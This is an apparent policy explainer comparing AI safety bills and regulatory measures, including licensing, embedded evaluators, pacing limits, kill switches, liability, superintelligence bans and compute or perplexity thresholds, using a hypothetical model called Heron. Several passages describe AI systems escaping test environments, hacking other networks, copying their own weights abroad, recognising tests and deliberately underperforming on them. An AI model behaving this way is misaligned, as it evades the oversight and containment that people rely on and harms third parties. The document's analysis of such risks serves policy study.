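| Approval before release | No, but the government can block a model | Yes | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
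| Liability | — | — | Developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties |
| Pacing | No direct limits | No direct limits | The regulator can limit growth in capabilities or the inputs to development |
| Start date | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a large change for the FRONTIER Act, whose July version had a Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. That version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which still considered the bill unusually promising. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the override had no end date. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, which suggests the change may have lost the bill Republican support.

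The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe their federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justifies the bill by pointing out that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy emphasises clear rules and an outside check before companies widely release their most powerful systems.

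### Testing and licensing

The federal bills all call for testing before release, and the EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The bills differ on what happens after the tests.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation would examine Heron's hacking ability, and the company would then decide whether to sell Heron. Officials who disagreed would have to intervene before September. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised this arrangement in the July version because the company would weigh the risks and benefits of a release it had a strong incentive to make. The group gave the bill credit for letting the government halt deployment, but thought Congress should debate whether the company should make the first decision.

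The MONITOR Act would keep Heron off the market until the regulator approved it. An overworked or undecided regulator would therefore delay the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the same regulator would let it through. Licensing is safer when officials are slow and the model is dangerous, but worse when the model is harmless or, like many hacking tools, urgently useful to defenders.

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That could still change a lot for companies, because a statute could give them a published standard and a right of appeal, which Anthropic and OpenAI lacked in June.

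Any such rule depends on having enough competent testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about another blueprint for federal rules, which would bind companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the federal unit that tests AI models. If it had three teams and each thorough evaluation took a team six weeks, it could finish about 26 a year. But if five companies each released a new version every month, there would be 60 versions to evaluate. CAISI would have to test fewer than half of them, test them all superficially, or keep companies waiting.

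Private testers could share that work, but their industry would have to grow almost from nothing. The Institute suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to examine, government testers might be faster as well as more independent. That counts in favour of the SAFE AI Act over its rivals, if Congress pays for the staff.

Tests and licences tied to release leave a larger gap, however. By release, Heron would already have been in use inside the company for three months. During that time it could have damaged other companies' systems, as it nearly did in August, or a thief could have copied its weights. A company might also keep its best model to itself indefinitely and so never need a release licence.

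### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators in the companies to close this gap. They would test a model before a company deployed it, publicly or internally. They would start testing Heron in June, before engineers could use it for daily work, and might discover its hacking ability a month earlier than the company did.

American nuclear regulation offers a close precedent for resident AI evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and they can walk through the control room and talk to staff without waiting for a report from the owner. A resident AI evaluator could similarly notice that a test environment had an open internet connection, which a regulator in Washington would not learn from reading a safety plan.

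Internal use matters more as companies hand AI research over to AI. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system trains a more powerful successor, which trains another, with little human involvement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that some people expected AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the following summer. Heron's most important user would then be the company that made it, and the public might see only the third or fourth model in the sequence.

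Even embedded evaluators would miss some dangers. Heron's escape happened during a test, and a rule that requires testing before deployment doesn't by itself make the testing safe. Evaluators would need authority over how the company contains its experiments, and perhaps over training too. They would also have to deal with models that can recognise tests. An inspector who spends years in the company's offices, and might want a job there later, could easily become too sympathetic to the company.

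Before he wrote his bill, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation must require all companies to have monitors inside them, an idea he called one of the most promising he had heard. Voluntary monitoring has a weakness, because the least careful company is the one most likely to refuse it.

The SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is its timetable. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures wouldn't start until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this "a very, very long wait". A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but companies could keep developing stronger models in the meantime. Congress could shorten the wait for the simplest duties, such as giving evaluators access, and leave more time for detailed standards.

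### Limits on how fast AI improves

All the measures so far concern whether a particular model is safe enough. Pacing addresses a different worry, that AI may improve faster than people can learn to test it, defend against it or write laws about it. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to address this directly. Under the bill, CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

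The revised FRONTIER Act is more modest. It recognises self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk but sets no speed limit.

California's proposals are more detailed. In November, a report that Governor Newsom had commissioned recommended that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised that from January he would work with the legislature on the recommendations. On 7 December, state senators introduced several bills. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), they include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

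Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, examines SB 27, a California bill in which state senator Josh Becker sets out several ways to slow AI development. Companies could use only a set share of their computing power for AI research. They would have to spend a minimum amount on safety and security, and wait before using a new model to do AI research. The government could also limit how fast capabilities advance, or cap them outright, and change these limits over time.

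Suppose Heron's maker has a million chips and uses 60% of them for research. A law limiting research to 40% of a company's chips would cut its research chips from 600,000 to 400,000, and it could use the rest to serve customers. But if the company then doubled its total to two million, the same limit would allow 800,000 research chips, more than it used before the law. A proportional limit therefore gives companies a reason to buy more chips, and it slows them down without stopping them unless officials keep lowering the percentage.

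Suppose a new model takes 12 months of research at today's speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company starts using it. The table shows how long the next three models would take with no waiting period, and with a three-month waiting period during which the company has to use the previous model for research.

| Successor | Research speed with the newest model | Time without a delay | Time with a three-month delay |
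|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times today's | 6 months | 7.5 months |
| Second | 4 times today's | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 8 times today's | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Total | | 10.5 months | 15 months |

The delay adds 1.5 months each time, which matters little for the first successor but doubles the time for the third. It helps most when each model arrives much sooner than the last, which is the situation people fear most. It also gives testers three months with a model before it starts shaping its successor. But nobody knows how much each model would speed up research. The example also assumes that companies obey a rule about software on their own computers, which inspectors may find hard to check.

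Pacing would also delay useful things such as better medicines and defences against hackers. And a limit in one state or country could shift the lead to another. Mowshowitz, who follows AI policy closely, endorsed SB 27 but said he wouldn't have supported a bill like it a year earlier, because he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects it to take twenty years could accept his reasoning and still oppose the bill.

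### Orders to halt

An order to halt is the only measure here that could have stopped Heron immediately in August. It requires an official with the legal authority to issue it and a company technically able to carry it out.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, covers both. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, had also said he backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue",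 Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

The ability to throttle a model is useful when switching it off could do harm. If Heron were already running in hospitals, for example, a shutdown could hurt patients, so officials might hesitate until it was too late. They could slow it down or cut off its internet access with fewer doubts.

The power to stop a product overnight is open to abuse, so the July version of the FRONTIER Act included several protections. According to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A company that disobeyed an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation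 per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

The daily penalty is far heavier than anything in the state laws, but a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. Some companies could afford to pay for a while, so the threat of prosecution may matter more.

The July bill would have barred federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had none of the bill's protections in June, when the Commerce Department used export law to force its models offline. The bill might have prevented a repeat, although officials could still have claimed a different reason.

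Strict control also depends on how much harm must be at stake before officials can act. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the government's power would have applied only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Under such a threshold, Heron would be a difficult case. It can break into well-defended networks and might cause $1 billion of damage, but in August it has caused none, so officials would have to persuade a judge with a forecast.

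A halt order also comes too late for some dangers, because it only works on copies that the developer controls. If a thief has taken Heron's weights, or Heron has copied them to a computer in another country, those copies can keep running even after the company shuts down every machine it owns. Officials must also know about a danger before they can order a halt, so a kill switch is much more useful with incident reports and inspectors.

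### Making developers pay

Liability can work alongside any of these measures. Under ordinary negligence law, the company whose server Heron entered would have to show that Heron's maker had been careless, perhaps by leaving a test environment connected to the internet. The maker would hold most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the victim would have to show only that Heron caused the damage. The SAFE AI Act moves in this direction by making developers liable for unintended actions against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies. That is closer to negligence, because a company that had taken reasonable care would have met its duty.

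The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the hardest part of such a regime to define. Liability for severe harm gives companies a reason to take their other duties seriously, but it still needs a workable standard.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* offers one answer, in which the law becomes stricter as a system combines more of three qualities: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strict liability would apply where all three are high, and several companies involved in the harm could each be liable for the full amount. Developers of less dangerous systems would have a "safe harbour", meaning that victims would have to prove fault as usual. Aguirre applies the same idea to regulation:

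| Qualities in which the system is strong | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on the risk and use |
| Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approved safety and security plan | Approved safety case, with further requirements such as an off switch |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk of major harm is below an agreed level. Aguirre would prohibit any system above a fixed cap on computing power until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap.

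A program that predicts the shapes of proteins might do so extremely well, but it is narrow and doesn't act by itself, so it would have only one of the three qualities. Heron can do almost any office task and work alone for days. Its maker would need approval in February, before training began and before the testing and licensing rules in the federal bills would apply. If the company made a version that only answered questions, it might avoid both the approval requirement and strict liability. Aguirre wants companies to have that incentive.

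The scheme has a weakness, because companies can add autonomy later. A customer could connect the question-answering version of Heron to a browser and a simple program that keeps giving it new instructions. The scheme would need a rule for who then becomes responsible. Otherwise companies would have a financial incentive to sell the parts separately and let customers make the dangerous combination.

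### Prohibition

The most severe option is to ban some systems completely. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon. The statement was short and did not include details of enforcement.

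In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, turned the idea into a bill. The bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before releasing a model to the public.

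Development of advanced AI would stop until that department existed and had written its safety rules. If that took two years, the pause would last two years, whereas under the SAFE AI Act companies could keep building while the regulator prepared. The pause would protect the public from the effects of bureaucratic delay, but an administration that disliked AI could keep it in place by never finishing the rules.

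A ban, unlike a licence, would not require the department to judge whether a superintelligence was safe. Critics worry about the scale of the intervention. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar said some people in the technology industry had opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department to seek such an agreement.

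The ban on superintelligence wouldn't by itself cover Heron, which could attack a hospital without exceeding human cognition in general. But Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Taken literally, that wording might cover models that people already use, since some models have made false statements in laboratory tests. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, so the department would have to decide how much deception or help with weapons was too much. It would have to make its first judgment about Heron from a plan, before training showed what the model could do.

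## How can a law tell which systems need strict rules?

Officials who had to judge Heron from a plan would have no test results, because the model wouldn't exist yet. Legislators have mostly dealt with this by setting a threshold for training compute and regulating the models above it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Ideally, the measure used would be available before a model is built, hard for companies to game, and closely related to how dangerous the system is. Every measure in use or under discussion lacks at least one of these properties.

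### Counting operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a common approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connections in the network, and D is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the connections. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

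6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

These figures are close to those of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. The result is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations but below the 10^26 threshold in American laws such as California's SB 53. So the EU would presume that this model poses a systemic risk, but California wouldn't treat it as a frontier model.

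Few developers can reach either threshold. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading 2023 AI chip in training, would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. 20,000 such chips would need about five months. A university or small start-up can't cross the threshold by accident, and a company that crosses it leaves evidence in its chip orders and electricity bills.

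Because the estimate comes early, legal duties can start before training ends. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold. SB 53 likewise covers developers that have begun training a model and intend to use enough compute to meet the law's threshold.

Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a small, specialised model can be just as harmful as a large one. That objection applies to any threshold based on training compute. Biden's 2023 order partly addressed it by setting the threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

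### Does later training count?

Both the EU and California count computation used after the first stage of training, so a company can't avoid the rules by stopping just below the threshold and doing the rest of the work later. The AI Act uses the cumulative total, which includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would cross California's threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

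Compute thresholds are harder to apply when one model is derived from another. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, and the small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. SB 53 doesn't clearly count the compute used to train the large model toward the small model's total. The EU's rule on synthetic data would count the compute used to generate the answers, but not obviously the far larger amount used to train the model that generated them. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distilled versions of frontier models if the distilled version cost more than $5 million to make.

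A law also has to deal with companies that modify someone else's model. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a version of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model. Without this threshold, a company could have made large changes to a regulated model and argued that its own share of the work was too small for the law to cover.

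None of these totals includes the compute a model uses after training. A model that fails at a problem in one minute may solve it in an hour, with no change to its weights. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger training runs would produce the most advanced AI, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning instead.

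### The same ability for a sixth of the compute

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed this count includes the later stages of training. Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore not be "frontier models" under California law.

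Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26 training operations. If so, SB 53 covers the models that caused the most alarm in 2026, but may miss nearly as capable models trained with less compute.

The gap will probably grow as companies learn to train models more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Epoch AI explains that the method compares the growth in models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, and credits better software with any growth that extra compute can't explain. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, which is below even the EU's threshold.

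If training Heron took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it would be just above the threshold for SB 53 to apply. A year later, a rival could train a model that is equally good at hacking with 2 × 10^25 operations, and SB 53 wouldn't apply to it.

The sixfold figure is an average and may be wrong for small developers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Assuming a sixfold gain every year could therefore exaggerate how soon a group with few chips will catch up.

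Lowering the line every year, the obvious remedy, would bring in models that nobody is worried about. A line of 1.7 × 10^25, for example, would cover the 2024 Llama model, which used more compute than many newer and better models. The line could instead rise as the leading companies spend more, so that it always covers only the largest training runs. That would suit a law about whichever systems are newest and least understood. It would not suit a law about a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen, because training a model with that ability costs less every year.

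Someone also needs the authority to correct the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold, and it can apply the strict rules to a model below it if the model is capable enough. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that those rules shouldn't apply to it. California's definitions are harder to change. Legislators removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust one of SB 53's definitions by regulation, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. The California Department of Technology has asked for comments on the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but changing them will take another law.

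### Revenue

SB 53 also uses revenue, but only to decide which developers above the compute threshold have the heaviest duties. An early analysis for the California State Assembly describes a revenue threshold of $100 million a year, meant to spare smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million in response to opposition.

Revenue is good for deciding who can afford an audit, because companies know their revenue and accountants already check it. A company could try to put its AI research in a separate firm with no sales, but SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates.

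A revenue threshold is a poor way to identify dangerous systems. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024 without having a product to sell. A company like that could build a very powerful model, use it only for its own research, and stay below any revenue threshold. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company and be almost as easy to check.

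### Testing for dangerous abilities

The most direct approach is to test whether a model can do what people fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. Only some of them can use the model, and the difference in success rates shows how much it helps. Several companies specify in advance, in their safety frameworks, which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards.

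A test like this would catch a dangerous model small and efficient enough to fall below a compute threshold, and would clear a huge, harmless one. But it needs a finished or nearly finished model, so officials can't use it to decide whether training should start. It also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, which is how Anthropic missed the recklessness of Mythos 5.

Developers also have an incentive to get low scores if high scores bring stricter rules, so a company may not try very hard to find out what its model can do. It could give the model poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions, and nobody could tell from the score. The model might also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

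The classified benchmark in the June 2026 order solves part of this problem, because companies can't train a model to do well or badly on questions they haven't seen. But a company can't work out beforehand whether the order will cover its model. The benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might never come under the framework.

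Even honest tests are becoming harder to build. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. The best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025. Models can't score much above 93% without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Once every leading model scores near that limit, the exam is no longer useful for comparing them.

The larger problem for regulators is that an easy test can't rule out danger. If a model fails a task that any attacker would have to do, that is some evidence that it isn't dangerous in that way, but passing every task shows only that its abilities extend beyond the test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that AI companies justify releases partly by citing upper limits on the risk from their models, and argues that the tests that can set such limits are running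 out.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues for a year, it will grow about tenfold, to some 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

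To find the point where such a model fails half the time, testers would need many tasks that take a skilled person weeks, and would have to pay people to do them for comparison. By the time they finished, the company might have a better model. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers. Planning a research programme or running a business takes as long, but people may disagree for years about whether someone did it well.

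### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that depends much less on having new tests. It is based on how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the model gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity over T tokens is:

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Perplexity is e raised to the power of log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" when they measure it after the first stage of training.

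Log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, has an advantage over counting operations because a company that trains more efficiently gets a better score even if it uses no more compute. OpenAI published the scores of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast. A compute threshold might have missed much of that change. But the test data was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

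Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes him as expecting new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. At 0.7, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave it about 40%. Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, which is partly why he wants a limit that doesn't depend on naming them.

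Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but he raised three objections. The measure doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning in the second stage of training. Companies can change the number by changing how they train or evaluate the model. And a limit on the first stage would push them to rely more on the second, which could be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives figures that support the first objection:

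| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, though o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 is barely better on OpenAI's curve than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

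Comparing companies' models is also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any common limit than they are. Officials could fix this by measuring the score per character, on a shared set of texts that no company had trained on.

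Deliberate cheating would be harder to stop. To stay within a limit, a company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it was. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but could miss a subtler one, and might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

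Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If someone stole those methods, or officials relaxed the limit, progress could suddenly jump. They still think the proposal would be better than nothing, because even a temporary delay would provide more time, but they would prefer to restrict the research itself as well.

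### Choosing a measure for each duty

| Measure | Can officials know it in advance? | Is it hard to game? | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Fairly, except through distillation | Less well each year |
| Revenue | Yes | Fairly, if affiliates count | Hardly at all |
| Published capability tests | No | No, unless outsiders run them well | Best, but only for the dangers tested |
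| Classified benchmark | No | More than a published test | Only for hacking, so far |
| Perplexity | Partly, from forecasts and early results | Only with expert auditors | Partly, because it misses later training |

A law can use different measures for different duties. It could use compute or research spending, which officials can know early, to determine which companies must report their training runs and admit testers. Officials could then use the test results to decide which models need a licence or a halt. If the first threshold is too low, a harmless model is tested unnecessarily, which is a much smaller mistake than banning it. That threshold should therefore be well below the level where danger is likely, and 10^26 operations is no longer that low.

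A law may not need to distinguish between systems if it imposes only light duties. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies. That is reasonable if the standards require companies to keep records or report accidents, but an annual audit costing millions would ruin many of them.

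Rules based on a model's size or skill also regulate self-improvement only indirectly, because the worry there is how a company uses the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its compute. A limit on automated research could use the first measure directly. But outsiders can't see whether people or AI wrote a company's code, so the law would depend on the company's own figures unless inspectors could check them from the inside.

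## Why would the rules have to be international, and could they be checked?

A government can send inspectors into companies on its own territory but not into a laboratory abroad. If a foreign company is building an equally dangerous system, strict domestic law may only change who finishes first. The strength of this main argument for international rules depends on how far harm from AI spreads, how easily developers can move, and whether anyone would slow down if others didn't.

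Shared international rules become necessary when no country could defend itself against a harm from AI. The clearest example is a superintelligence that people had lost control of, because a country that had banned it would be no safer than the one that built it. Other harms can cross borders too. People can copy a model's weights from one country to another, and an agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a server in Frankfurt. But cross-border harm doesn't always call for shared rules. Countries put up with a great deal of foreign hacking, for example, and mostly respond by improving their own defences.

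The worry that developers will move abroad is weaker, because large data centres and their power supplies take years to build, even if researchers can change countries in weeks. A law can also cover the models a company sells, wherever it trained them, as the EU's AI Act does. But companies can rent computing power abroad. IFP, a think tank in Washington, cites the White House's assertion that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. A law about sales also doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

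The argument for international rules therefore rests mostly on rivalry. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses, but a government that believed them would see little point in pausing alone.

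### A game between two states

Imagine two states, A and B, that each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race ahead with AI or to pace its development. The scores in the table are invented. A's score is listed first, and higher is better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Either way, A gets one more point by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies in summer 2026.

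A promise to pace doesn't change the result, because each state still gains a point by breaking it. A penalty can. Suppose inspectors catch a racing state with probability p, and it then suffers a sanction that costs it S points. On average, racing now scores 4 − pS if B paces and 2 − pS if B races. Pacing is better in both cases when:

pS > 1

The sanction has to exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 points if they catch one in ten. Ten points is over three times the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the table, so a treaty with poor inspection has to rely on threats so severe that nobody may believe them.

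Rival companies within one country face much the same incentives as rival countries, but their government can penalize those that break the rules. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China, so each would have to punish the other's violations, perhaps with trade sanctions or by resuming the race to build stronger AI.

The game changes if racing endangers the state that does it. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5, because a hasty developer might lose control of its own system. If B paces, A now does better by pacing too (3 against 2.5). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 against 1). Both pacing and both racing are now stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will pace with probability q, then on average:

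- pacing gives A 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q
- racing gives A 2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

Pacing is better for A when q, its confidence that B is pacing, is more than two-thirds. Inspections help here even if nobody punishes violations, because they can convince A that B is pacing. A modest penalty also helps. An expected penalty of 0.5 would be too small to work in the original game, but here it lowers the confidence A needs from two-thirds to one-third.

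If A's leaders see that racing is dangerous but think B's leaders don't, A will expect B to race and will race too. Governments therefore have good reason to discuss the evidence with each other even when they aren't ready to negotiate limits.

The model leaves out a lot. Real states choose again every month, so each can respond if the other cheats. This makes cooperation easier, unless one side could win before the other noticed. The two sides are also unequal. IFP estimates that the United States leads by about eight months and has roughly ten times China's computing power, so under a freeze the United States would have to give up a chance to extend its lead and China would have to accept being behind. Companies and armed forces also have their own interests, a third country could race while the first two paced, and inspectors can make false accusations. Most importantly, nobody knows the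 real scores, and much of the argument about AI risk is over whether racing alone is worth 4, 2.5 or much less.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

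*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The total soon passed 1,300. Willison (2026) also lists Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for governing superintelligence three years earlier. One early count, using company sizes estimated from LinkedIn, found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz cites that count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and adds that the share was much higher among senior people. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

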